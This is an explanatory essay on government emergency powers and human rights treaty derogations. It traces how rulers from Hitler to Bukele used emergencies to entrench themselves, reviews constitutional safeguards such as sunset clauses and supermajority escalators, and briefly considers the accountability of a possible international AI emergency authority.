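# Abuse of emergency powers, treaty safeguards against it, and the case of a global AI emergency authority

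## What are emergency powers and derogations?

An emergency power is authority to act outside the ordinary limits on government, available only in a declared or claimed crisis. It may let police search a house without the usual warrant, or let a president ban gatherings that the constitution would normally protect. Many constitutions and some human rights treaties allow these powers under conditions, partly because some rulers have used emergencies to stay in office and suppress opponents. International bodies have exercised emergency powers too. The problem of limiting them would also arise for an AI emergency authority, an international body that could declare an emergency over artificial intelligence and order or recommend measures in response.

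On 2 April 2026 President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador, citing serious internal unrest, issued Executive Decree 353, which declared a 60-day state of emergency in nine provinces and four smaller districts. There it suspended inviolability of the home, inviolability of correspondence and communications, freedom of movement, and freedom of assembly. Four days later Ecuador's diplomats in New York reported the decree to the UN Secretary-General. Their letter, which the United Nations circulated as *Ecuador* (2026), matched the suspended rights to Articles 12, 17 and 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty in which states promise to respect rights such as privacy, a fair trial and free assembly.

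The decree and the letter had different legal effects. Under Ecuadorian law, Noboa's decree created a state of emergency, the formal legal condition, declared by a government, in which it may use emergency powers. Those powers are what soldiers and police may then do. Under an earlier decree, they could raid homes at any hour without a prior court order, according to *¿Qué derechos se suspenden en el nuevo estado de excepción en Ecuador* (2025), by the Ecuadorian broadcaster Teleamazonas. The letter concerned Ecuador's promises to other countries. In it, Ecuador announced a derogation, a state's temporary suspension of some of its duties under a human rights treaty, as the treaty allows in an emergency. A government can declare an emergency, after a flood for example, and still keep every treaty promise, and it can also suspend rights without telling other countries.

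A derogation also differs from a limitation, a restriction of a right that a treaty allows even in normal times. A city that moves a march away from a hospital for public safety limits the right of assembly, but the right otherwise stays in force. A state that derogates sets aside part of its treaty obligation. The UN Human Rights Committee called the two "clearly distinct" in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), its main interpretation of the Covenant's emergency clause, though it said the principle of proportionality applies to both. It also thought that states derogate too readily. It wrote that the ordinary power to limit movement and assembly is generally sufficient in a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident.

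Ecuador's next decree fits that view. On 16 June 2026 Noboa declared another 60-day emergency, again citing serious internal unrest and this time covering ten provinces, but he suspended only the inviolability of the home and of correspondence. The government was thus fighting much the same conflict without suspending assembly. This does not prove that the first decree went too far, because gang violence is not among the Committee's examples and conditions may have changed between April and June. The June letter, in a second United Nations notice headed *Ecuador* (2026), still listed Article 12, which protects freedom of movement, although Ecuador no longer named movement among the suspended rights. The Secretary-General, whose role here is to pass such letters on, circulated it unchanged.

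Governments often blur the line between limitations and derogations. In March 2026, President Bernardo Arévalo of Guatemala decreed a 15-day emergency after gangs attacked the security forces and civilian authorities. In a letter recorded in the United Nations' *Guatemala* (2026), his ambassador wrote that the decree "restricts" three rights, including the Article 9 right to liberty and security of the person, which protects people against arbitrary detention. The word "restricts" suggests a limitation, but the ambassador sent the letter under the rule for derogations.

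The European Court of Human Rights deals with this vagueness by considering the derogation last. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), states usually announce only that their measures "may" involve a derogation. The Court therefore asks whether the measure would have been lawful in normal times, and examines the derogation only if it would not. In a Romanian case about the COVID-19 lockdown, the government had derogated from freedom of movement, but the applicant complained only under the article on liberty. The Court held in 2021 that this article did not apply, so it did not need to examine the derogation.

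### Why the law allows them, and what goes wrong

Governments usually justify emergency powers by citing the need for speed and secrecy. Ecuador's government cited both in November 2025, when it suspended the warrant requirement in five provinces. According to Teleamazonas, it argued that gangs used houses, warehouses and workshops as command posts and stores, that waiting for a judge's authorisation had hampered raids, and that acting without one preserved surprise and prevented leaks during court proceedings. The argument has force against an armed group that can empty a warehouse in an hour, but suspending the requirement also removes the judge's power to refuse a raid.

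Ordinary law may also fail to cover threats that nobody foresaw. Legislators design its rules and procedures for the dangers they can picture, and a new disease or a new kind of attack may not fit them. The law also has to let governments act early. The European Court has accepted that a state need not wait for disaster before taking measures, and that judges should assess the threat mainly on the facts known at the time.

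Emergency powers are troubling mainly because the person who declares the emergency usually has something to gain from it. In June 2026 President Rodrigo Paz of Bolivia declared a nationwide emergency after some 50 days of road blockades, which had caused shortages of food, fuel and medical supplies in places. The protesters behind the blockades were also demanding his resignation, as Regan and Mendoza (2026) reported in *Bolivia’s president declares state of emergency over blockade crisis*. Paz said that he had exhausted all dialogue, and the shortages were real. But the order cleared the way for soldiers to disperse the protesters as well as reopen the roads. In its letter to the United Nations (2026), Bolivia said it aimed to preserve constitutional order and ensure the supply of essential goods, and warned of possible restrictions on travel, movement, transit and assembly. An outsider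 could not tell from that letter whether Paz was protecting the country or his job, and he may well have been doing both.

Ecuador's repeated emergencies raise the same suspicion more gradually. Noboa declared at least five temporary states of emergency between August 2025 and September 2026, and in November 2026 he extended the latest by 30 days in eight provinces, as Teleamazonas reported in *Daniel Noboa renovó por 30 días el estado de excepción* (2026). When he made the August 2025 declaration, he was also proposing a referendum on constitutional changes, and some analysts thought he wanted to "upset the balance of power" and loosen the legal constraints on his agenda, according to MercoPress's *Ecuador* (2025). Ecuador's violence was among the worst in Latin America, so the suspicion alone does not show that the emergency was a pretext.

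According to the summary of Criddle's *Human Rights in Emergencies*, a 2016 collection by lawyers, philosophers and political scientists, states "frequently overstep" what international law permits in a crisis and violate even the prohibition of torture.

### Schmitt's claim and the reply to it

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, thought that no legal rule could cure this. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). By the exception he meant a crisis too grave for the normal legal order to deal with. He argued roughly that legal rules presuppose a normal situation in which judges and officials can apply them, and that nobody can list in advance every event that would end that situation, or everything a government would then have to do. In his view, somebody must therefore decide whether the exception has arrived and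 how to respond. Since no rule settles that decision, whoever makes it holds the final authority in the state, whatever the constitution provides. If Schmitt is right, conditions on emergency powers do little to restrain a ruler, because the ruler also decides when they apply.

The opposing view is that law can govern emergencies, including the decision to declare one. Alan Greene argued on the blog Strasbourg Observers in April 2020 that Schmitt's maxim had "tainted the debate" by setting emergency powers against the legal order they are supposed to protect and playing down their protective side. He wanted European states to declare formal emergencies over COVID-19. Doing so can help protect rights, because a government that declares an emergency has to name it, give reasons for it and accept the rules attached to it. A government may do none of this if it stretches its ordinary powers to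 cover the crisis instead. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly called official proclamation essential to the rule of law when people need it most.

Schmitt was largely right that law cannot foresee every emergency. Treaty drafters accepted this when they referred to a "public emergency" that threatens "the life of the nation" and did not attempt a list. But it does not follow that law cannot constrain emergency decisions. Judges apply open-ended standards such as "reasonable" every day, and someone else can still review a decision that no rule dictated in advance. Law can also divide the decision, so that a president declares the emergency, a parliament prolongs it and a court reviews it.

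Some of these reviews have gone against the government. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967 and claimed an emergency, the European Commission of Human Rights found no emergency that justified suspending treaty rights. In 2021 the European Court ruled similarly on an emergency that Armenia had declared in its capital during post-election protests, because the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation.

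Schmitt's argument still has some force. The European Court generally defers to governments on whether an emergency exists, and gives them a wide "margin of appreciation", its term for their latitude to judge their own situation. Reviewers are also vulnerable. Ecuador's Constitutional Court was due to review Noboa's decree of August 2025, and one of his referendum proposals that month would have allowed the impeachment of the court's members. Schmitt's maxim is a weak account of what law can do, but a fair description of a country where nobody independent is left to review the ruler.

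### The two treaties and their supervisors

Two treaties matter most here. The UN General Assembly adopted the ICCPR in 1966, and it came into force in 1976. It had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. China has signed it but not ratified it. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) opened for signature in 1950 and came into force in 1953. It binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a larger organisation separate from the European Union. Russia left the Convention system in 2022, after the Council expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine.

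The emergency clauses in the ICCPR (Article 4) and the ECHR (Article 15) are similar because the European drafters worked from an early draft of the UN text. Both allow a state to derogate only in a grave public emergency and only as far as the crisis strictly requires, and both prohibit derogation from certain rights. The American Convention on Human Rights also has an emergency clause, but the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does not.

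The treaties differ much more in who supervises them. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the ICCPR. It consists of 18 independent experts elected by the states parties for four-year terms, as Northeastern University's *Human Rights Committee* describes. They examine regular reports from every state party and consider complaints from individuals where the state concerned has accepted that procedure. They respond to the reports with "concluding observations", which contain concerns and recommendations, according to Refworld's *About UN Human Rights Committee (HRC)*. Their findings on complaints carry legal weight but do not bind a state as a court judgment would. The Committee's influence rests largely on its interpretation of the treaty, as in General Comment 29. *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, an essay on the work of the Committee's members, treats this shared interpretive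 work as their most important contribution.

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, can issue binding judgments. People who believe a member state has violated their rights can sue it there, and governments can also sue one another. A state that loses must comply, often by paying compensation, and a committee of the member states' governments checks whether it does. Until reforms in the late 1990s, the European Commission of Human Rights handled complaints first. It established the facts and gave a legal opinion, as in the Greek case, but only the Court and that committee could bind a state.

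How much supervision an emergency gets therefore depends on where the country is. Neither Ecuador nor Bolivia belongs to the Council of Europe, so under these two treaties the Committee can criticise their decrees but no court can strike them down. Ukraine is a party to both treaties. In May 2026 it notified the UN that it was extending martial law for another 90 days, a notice that the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists under *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. The European Court can hear complaints about what Ukraine does during those 90 days.

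### Who suspends, who orders and who answers

Both emergency clauses deal with a state that suspends its own treaty duties. In Ecuador, for example, the government that declared the emergency also sent in the soldiers, wrote to the UN, and has to defend itself before the Committee. A woman in Guayaquil whose house the army has searched therefore knows which government to complain about.

That clarity is lost when an international body orders states to act. The UN Security Council, for instance, can oblige member states to freeze the assets of people it names. A state that freezes an account still has its duties under the human rights treaties, but it can answer any complaint by saying it had no choice. The Council, which chose the measure, is not a party to either treaty. It has no duties under them to suspend, so it need not proclaim an emergency, notify anyone or show strict necessity under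 either clause.

An international body may also act directly on individuals or firms, without going through a state. The European Commission does this in ordinary times when it fines companies for breaking competition law. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts, but the EU has still not joined the ECHR. Negotiators finished a draft accession agreement in March 2023, and the question went to the EU's Court of Justice in January 2026. UN peacekeepers and administrators have also held direct authority over people. The lawyer Scott Sheeran's chapter on derogation in peacekeeping, in Criddle's collection, has the words "legal vacuum" in its title.

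An AI emergency authority could take either of these last two forms. If it told governments to shut down a company's data centre, the company could at least sue the government that did so. If it sent the order directly to the company, there might be no court with jurisdiction over the authority, unless the states that founded the authority had created one.

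## How have rulers used emergencies to entrench themselves?

When national rulers take office, courts, a parliament and an electorate can usually stop or remove them. Some rulers have used an emergency to escape all three. This is entrenchment, the use of office to make one's own removal from power harder.

The best-known cases follow a similar sequence. The ruler declares an emergency, often after a real attack or collapse of order, and begins to govern by decree. Parliament stops meeting, gives up its powers or keeps approving the ruler's measures, while the courts lose the authority to review the decrees or become afraid to use it. Police detain opponents without bringing them promptly before a judge. Newspapers close or censor themselves, and the next election or referendum takes place under these conditions. The government renews the emergency, sometimes for decades. Finally, it writes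 the powers it most wants to keep into ordinary law or a new constitution, so it can end the emergency without losing them. Few rulers have taken every step, and some took them in a different order.

### Germany in 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, leading a coalition cabinet with only three Nazis. On the night of 27 February an arsonist burned the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed the president to suspend seven basic rights to restore public security and order. The decree suspended all seven "until further notice". Police could now hold people without charge, ban newspapers and meetings, open letters and search homes at will. The decree also let the central government take over the powers of the federal states, which ran most of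 the police.

As a safeguard, Article 48 required the president to withdraw his measures if the Reichstag demanded it. By the time a new Reichstag met, it could no longer make that demand. Police and stormtroopers had arrested thousands of Communists, and the government had shut down the Communist press and much of the Social Democratic press. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March.

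On 23 March 1933, in a hall full of stormtroopers, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws on its own, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent, many of them in custody or in hiding. The 444 votes would have been enough even if all the absent deputies had come and voted no. To reach two thirds, the government needed the Catholic Centre Party, whose leaders had Hitler's spoken promises and good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

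The Enabling Act passed 24 days after the fire, and by mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal one. Hitler skipped the last step of replacing the constitution, and he had no need to end the emergency. The Enabling Act had a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless it is renewed. The Act was due to lapse after four years, but a Reichstag made up of Nazis renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. The Fire Decree stayed in force until Germany's defeat in 1945.

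### India and Turkey

Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi sought emergency powers when she was at risk of losing her seat in parliament. On 12 June 1975 a High Court judge in Allahabad voided her 1971 election over campaign offences and barred her from elected office for six years. While her appeal was pending, she asked President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed to proclaim that "internal disturbance" threatened India's security, and he signed the proclamation late on 25 June. By the time her cabinet learned of it the next morning, police had arrested the main opposition leaders and officials had cut the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi. A commission of inquiry led by J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, later counted about 110,000 detentions during the 21-month emergency.

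Gandhi kept parliament open and used it to entrench herself. With many opposition members in prison, it passed constitutional amendments that stopped the courts from reviewing an emergency declaration or the prime minister's own election. It also extended its own term, postponing the election due in 1976. In April of that year the Supreme Court held, by four to one, that detainees could not challenge their detention while the emergency lasted.

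In January 1977, Gandhi called an election, released most of the opposition's leaders and relaxed censorship. She had taken nearly every other step to entrench herself, but she had not taken the most important one, ensuring that she would win the election. She lost in March, and the emergency ended the same month. A later parliament restored judicial review of emergency declarations. Historians still disagree about why she took the risk. She may have expected to win, since a censored press was a poor guide to what voters thought of her.

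On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and about 250 people died. Five days later Erdoğan declared an emergency, which allowed him and his cabinet to issue decrees with the force of law on matters that the emergency required. They used the decrees to dismiss long lists of people by name. By 2019 the government had jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup, dismissed over 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups, according to the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). The Constitutional Court ruled in October 2016 that it had no power to review the decrees. In November police arrested the two leaders of the pro-Kurdish HDP, the third-largest party in parliament.

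A coup attempt can justify arresting the plotters, but it is much harder to see how it justifies a new system of government. On 16 April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, Erdoğan held a referendum on constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and let the president issue decrees in ordinary times. The amendments passed with 51.4 per cent of the vote, after a campaign in which officials had obstructed rallies for a "no" vote. With a margin that small, the emergency may well have decided the result, though nobody can prove it.

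Erdoğan won the presidential election of June 2018, also under the emergency. He could let it lapse that July, after seven renewals, because he no longer needed it. Within weeks parliament passed a law that kept some of the powers for another three years, including a quick procedure for dismissing public officials. Lawyers and political scientists call this a ratchet, the process by which a temporary emergency power becomes permanent. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over some of the detentions, but only after the referendum.

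Erdoğan's entrenchment began before the emergency. *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, the Israel Democracy Institute's comparison of five former or damaged democracies, dates the start of Turkey's decline years earlier, to trials of senior officers and tighter control over judges and the media. It calls the emergency "pivotal" because the government could then do quickly, and on a much larger scale, what it had been doing piecemeal.

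### El Salvador and Hungary

El Salvador's emergency is now in its fifth year. Gangs killed 62 people there in one day in March 2022. On 27 March the Legislative Assembly, at President Nayib Bukele's request, suspended several constitutional rights. Police could then hold suspects without a hearing for 15 days instead of 72 hours, and could intercept communications without a warrant. They no longer had to tell people why they were arresting them or let them see a lawyer, according to the Associated Press report *Congreso de El Salvador aprueba nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción* (Pulso, 2026).

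The constitution limits such a suspension to 30 days. It permits an extension if the original circumstances persist, and the government relies on Salvadoran case law that accepts repeated extensions as long as each decree keeps to the limit, according to Infobae's *La Asamblea Legislativa extiende el régimen de excepción por otros 30 días* (2026). Under each decree, the rights return automatically unless the Assembly votes again, which it has always done. On 24 November 2026 it voted 57 to one for the 57th extension, which runs to 26 December, as Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reported. The Assembly voted on the request without following the usual legislative procedure.

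By then the authorities had detained more than 93,694 people in a country of some six million, and courts had convicted more than 12,500 of them, about 13 per cent, according to the decree summarised in Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). Bukele has said that 8,000 innocent people have gone free. Salvadoran rights groups had documented 488 deaths in custody by February 2026. Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026) reported that Amnesty International had counted at least 470 up to July, and had said that the pattern of mass arbitrary detention, torture and deaths might amount to crimes against humanity. Both death counts may be too low.

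The Salvadoran government defends the emergency by claiming more than 1,377 days without a homicide since Bukele took office in 2019, and the fall in killings has made him very popular. But its reasoning would support renewal whether or not killings had fallen. If gangs were still killing people, that would show that the emergency was necessary. Now that there are few killings, the government says that lifting the measure would put the gains at risk. In November its evidence of a continuing threat included encrypted messages, the recruitment of minors and the use of gang symbols, which are problems for the police but much less serious than the 62 murders in one day that prompted the emergency.

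El Salvador has rolled back some of its emergency powers. The first decree suspended freedom of association, the right to a defence, the limit on detention before a hearing, and the privacy of communications. Later decrees suspend only the last three, according to Infobae's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026). But the Assembly has changed the criminal code so that belonging to a gang carries 20 to 40 years in prison and leading one up to 60, and those penalties will remain after the emergency ends.

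Bukele began removing the obstacles to his own rule before the emergency, and by other means. In May 2021, ten months before it began, the Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the country's highest constitutional court. That September their replacements ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid. He won it in February 2024, under the emergency, with about 85 per cent of the vote. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits. The emergency helped him by making him popular and his critics cautious, but the Assembly had already replaced the judges who might have questioned the emergency's 57 renewals.

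Viktor Orbán in Hungary also had most of his control before he ruled by decree. His party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, adopted a new constitution the next year, and gradually brought the courts and much of the media under its influence. It also rewrote the emergency provisions several times to widen the government's powers and reduce oversight. According to researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute, the country has lived under successive, sometimes overlapping emergencies since 2015, over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine.

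The best-known of these laws dates from 30 March 2020, when parliament allowed Orbán to rule by decree with no end date. *Pandemic Backsliding*, from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, describes the law's prison terms of up to five years as a penalty for reporting on COVID-19. The text of the law covered false or distorted claims, but journalists could not be sure in advance what a prosecutor would call distorted. Parliament ended the arrangement in June 2020 but at the same time passed a law that made a new health emergency easier to declare. In May 2022 it amended the constitution to make a war in a neighbouring country a ground for an emergency, and the government immediately declared one over Ukraine. Some of the decrees had little to do with the crisis that supposedly justified them, such as one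 issued under the pandemic powers in February 2022 that restricted teachers' right to strike.

Orbán did not use mass detention or close parliament, where he had the votes he needed. He kept holding elections, on terms that favoured him, and in April 2026 he lost one to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. The last extension of the Ukraine emergency under his government ran into May 2026. Sixteen years of advantages, including a decade of overlapping emergencies, made him hard to remove but did not prevent his defeat.

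### Variants, and rulers who needed no emergency

Ferdinand Marcos used martial law to stay in power past a term limit. The Philippine constitution allowed him two terms, and his second was due to end in December 1973. He announced martial law in September 1972, closed Congress and jailed leading opponents. In January 1973 he declared a new constitution ratified after local assemblies voted on it, largely by show of hands. He lifted martial law in 1981 but kept the power to legislate by decree, and he stayed in office until a popular uprising drove him out in 1986.

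Egypt was under emergency rule from 1956 to 1964, 1967 to 1980, 1981 to 2012 and 2017 to 2021. Hosni Mubarak governed for almost thirty years entirely under emergency rule, and some estimates put the number of political prisoners under him as high as 30,000. He inherited emergency rule as the existing system, so he never had to turn an emergency against the constitution. Within days of the last emergency ending in October 2021, parliament wrote some emergency powers into permanent law.

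Other rulers have entrenched themselves without declaring an emergency. Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, distinguish a rapid and near-complete collapse of democratic institutions from a slow erosion, which they call "constitutional retrogression". Emergencies suit a rapid collapse, but erosion can proceed through ordinary votes and appointments. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took control of the Constitutional Tribunal soon after winning the 2015 election by refusing to seat judges whom the previous parliament had elected and installing its own. In 2020, during a pandemic for which Russia never declared a national state of emergency, Vladimir Putin pushed through constitutional amendments that allow him to stay in office until 2036.

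Some governments fall in between. They use something much like an emergency power under another name, so a count of formal declarations would miss it. Venezuela's National Assembly passed an enabling law in 2000 that temporarily handed much of its legislative power to Hugo Chávez, who issued 49 decrees under it. Researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute also put India under Narendra Modi in this group, and describe his government's many presidential orders as undeclared rule by executive decree.

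### How common is it?

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) was the first statistical study of whether emergencies go together with democratic decline. It compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016, combining records of declared emergencies with V-Dem's ratings of democracy, which draw on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. Democracies were 59 per cent more likely to go into decline while an emergency was in force, after allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality. A revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), raised the figure to 75 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years.

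These figures are relative increases. If a democracy's risk of starting to decline were 2 per cent in a normal year (an invented number), a 75 per cent rise would bring it to 3.5 per cent in a year with an emergency. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The change from 59 to 75 per cent between editions suggests that the size of the effect depends on how the researchers set up the analysis, although both editions found a higher risk during emergencies.

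In their popular account for Good Authority, Lührmann and Rooney counted 54 cases since the 1970s in which V-Dem's experts saw a democracy erode substantially or break down. They reported that when a significant decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse in 86 per cent of cases. This figure covers only countries already in serious decline, so it is not the share of all emergencies that end in dictatorship.

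Another measure of abuse is how often governments break their own rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* compiles 853 emergency declarations and classifies 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. But the count leaves out abuse that stays within the rules. Whether or not El Salvador's emergency is abusive, each of its extensions had a vote, a decree and a thirty-day limit.

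### Do emergencies cause the decline?

Lührmann and Rooney's results fit at least three explanations. First, emergency powers may themselves damage democracy by letting a ruler arrest opponents and bypass parliament. Second, would-be autocrats may declare more emergencies, in which case the emergency is mostly a sign of what they were going to do anyway. Third, a war or an insurgency may hurt democracy directly and also lead the government to declare an emergency. Controlling for income and inequality does little to distinguish these explanations, because economic data don't measure a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge the problem and compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and also make the patient worse.

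Natural disasters offer a partial test of whether emergency powers themselves damage democracy, since governments can't cause an earthquake to justify using them. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found no association between natural disasters and democratic decline, but it did find one for emergencies that governments declared over domestic, man-made events. If emergency powers were harmful by themselves, they should do some damage after natural disasters too. The comparison is imperfect because an emergency after a flood tends to be local and short, and it seldom gives a government grounds to arrest its critics. Unrest can also weaken a democracy directly, with or without emergency powers. Still, the result makes it hard to blame emergency powers alone.

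Writing generous emergency powers into a constitution may also make emergencies more likely. According to *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation based on the constitutions of democracies since 1816, strong emergency provisions give leaders an incentive to invite crises in which they can use them.

There is some evidence that emergency powers are not the main way rulers use emergencies to entrench themselves. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might lead to democratic decline: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two are more likely than the first. This conclusion covers only terrorism and rests more on argument than on data.

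The Israel Democracy Institute's researchers found a "clear link" between emergencies and faster democratic decline. But they chose five countries that had all declined substantially, so their study can show how emergencies contributed there and cannot show how often emergencies are harmless. (One of the five is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk-yeol's martial law of December 2024 failed within a night.)

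On balance, the national cases suggest that emergencies mostly speed up a democratic decline that a ruler has already begun. Orbán, Erdoğan and Bukele had all weakened their courts before they relied heavily on emergency powers. Gandhi is the best counterexample, because she had won a large majority in 1971 and turned to an emergency only when a judge threatened her career. Hitler had been chancellor for only four weeks when the Reichstag burned, so the decline under him began almost with the emergency. Both leaders had strong motives, and the emergencies gave them powers they could not have obtained by an ordinary vote.

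### Bolivia in 2026

Bolivia's emergency has several of the features that accompanied decline elsewhere. The road blockades were a domestic crisis, President Paz's job was at stake, and parliament loosened the rules shortly before he used them. In May 2026 more than two thirds of the deputies voted to repeal a 2020 law that strictly limited emergencies, as Newsbeast's *«Πράσινο φως» στην Βολιβία για χρήση του στρατού κατά των μαζικών διαδηλώσεων* reported. On 8 June Paz signed its replacement, Law 1740, which authorises the army to help the police clear roads. *Bolivia’s president signs law giving him new emergency powers* (Gamba Fadul, 2026) reported that more than 90 blockades were in place at the time, and that the country's ombudsman had linked at least seven deaths to delayed medical care and blocked emergency transport. Paz declared the emergency twelve days after signing the law.

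Law 1740 also raised the maximum length of an emergency from 60 days to 90. This let Paz wait until September to go back to the legislature, which the old limit would have required him to do in August. Fritze (2026), in *Zu viel Militär, zu wenig Kontrolle*, does not consider the longer maximum unlawful in itself, but she argues that the reform as a whole weakens parliamentary control, removes limits on the use of the army, and shifts protection from citizens to the security forces.

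Legislators then approved another 90 days, with 100 votes from the 158 members present. Ministers supported the request with twelve reports, all from the police, the armed forces or the two ministries in charge of them, according to Los Tiempos' *El estado de excepción busca frenar conflictos; no restringue derechos* (2026). The defence minister, Ernesto Justiniano, conceded that the country was calmer than three months before, as Diario Co Latino's *Bolivia prolonga estado de excepción ante temor de un rebrote de conflictividad* reported. He pointed to a few recent blockades in the east but mainly argued that large ones might return. In June the government had wanted to reopen closed roads. By September it mostly wanted to prevent new closures, a reason a government can always give.

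There is also evidence against entrenchment. The legislature must approve or reject a declaration within 72 hours, and it debated the extension for almost nine hours. Freedom of expression and due process remain in force. Coca growers, farmers, teachers and pensioners kept demonstrating under the emergency, and business groups had asked for the extension, according to the Associated Press report in Vanguardia, *Congreso boliviano prorroga estado de excepción por 90 días ante posibles protestas*. Paz has not used the emergency to change the rules on his own tenure.

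On 1 December 2026 Vice-President Edmand Lara, who presides over the legislature, announced that the leaders of the party groups had agreed not to support another extension of the state of emergency. His reason, quoted in Red Uno's *Jefes de bancadas indican que no respaldarán ampliar el estado de excepción* (2026), was that the emergency makes it difficult to amend the constitution, which the parties want to do mainly to attract investment. Bolivia's constitution forbids starting a constitutional reform while an emergency is in force, a rule Turkey did not have in 2017.

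The agreement does not bind the deputies, and Paz could still ask them for more time. Los Tiempos gives the end date as 20 December, while Diario Co Latino gives 17 December, which is two 90-day periods after 20 June. If the party leaders keep their word, the emergency will end after about six months, and Law 1740 will remain available to Paz and his successors.

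## Which constitutional limits on emergency power have held?

Bolivia's ban on starting a constitutional reform during an emergency is one of several safeguards meant to prevent abuses like those of 1933 and after. Some constitutions separate the person who declares an emergency from the person who uses the powers. Others set an early end date, require a larger majority for each renewal, protect parliament from closure, or let judges annul the declaration. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, found emergency provisions in nine in ten countries' constitutions, so there is plenty of experience for judging these safeguards.

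### Separating the declaration from the powers

The oldest limit is meant to stop rulers from declaring emergencies for their own benefit. In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the two consuls, who normally governed, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so declaring an emergency meant handing power to somebody else, and the consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. He depended on the Senate for money and could not launch an offensive war.

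*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, recounts that about ninety men held the Roman dictatorship over three hundred years and none stayed past his term. Some had only ceremonial or other minor duties, so the record is a little less impressive. The limits also depended on the loyalty of the men who ran the Republic. The office fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and held it with no time limit. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

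Ackerman does not recommend the Roman rule today, because voters now choose experienced politicians to govern and it would be odd to remove a leader like Churchill just when the country needed him. Modern constitutions more often let the executive declare the emergency and leave parliament to decide whether it continues. Germany is stricter about an armed attack, normally requiring a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag, its lower house, before a "state of defence" begins.

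### End dates and growing majorities

A sunset clause is meant to keep emergency powers from becoming permanent. It requires the government to win a vote to extend an emergency, instead of leaving opponents to win a vote to end it. But the same majority can keep approving extensions, as El Salvador's Assembly has done 57 times under a 30-day limit.

Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency to be extended only once. The president can declare one for up to 90 days, and the Sejm, the more powerful house of parliament, can extend it for up to 60 more. Ackerman thinks this is too rigid, because the emergency has to end even if the danger has not, and governments will then be tempted to act outside the law. In 2021 the government did something milder and used an ordinary law to keep an emergency power. That September, President Andrzej Duda declared an emergency along the border with Belarus,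 whose government was steering migrants across it, and the authorities kept journalists and aid workers out of the area. The limit held, and the emergency expired at the end of November after its single extension. By then parliament had passed a law that let the interior minister close the same strip, and he kept it closed until the middle of 2022.

Ackerman's alternative is the supermajority escalator, a rule that raises the majority needed to renew an emergency as it continues. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and for at most two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Continuing it for the next two months would take 60 per cent, the two months after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. After an emergency lapsed, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall on the same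 timetable, so a government could not declare another the next day with a bare majority.

Ackerman expects this to change how politicians behave from the start. Legislators who voted for the emergency in the first frightening weeks have shown that they are tough, so they can oppose it later at less risk to their careers. A president who will need opposition votes in two months has a reason to use the powers gently, but also a stronger reason to hide abuses. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, the chair, and immediate access to all documents. He would also require a public report on the whole emergency within a year of its end.

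No country has adopted the full scheme, but South Africa has a simpler one. Its National Assembly can first extend an emergency by a simple majority, for up to three months, and each later extension needs 60 per cent of all members. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. No government has used the provision. During COVID-19 the cabinet relied instead on a disaster law that let a minister renew the measures every month without a vote, which she did for two years.

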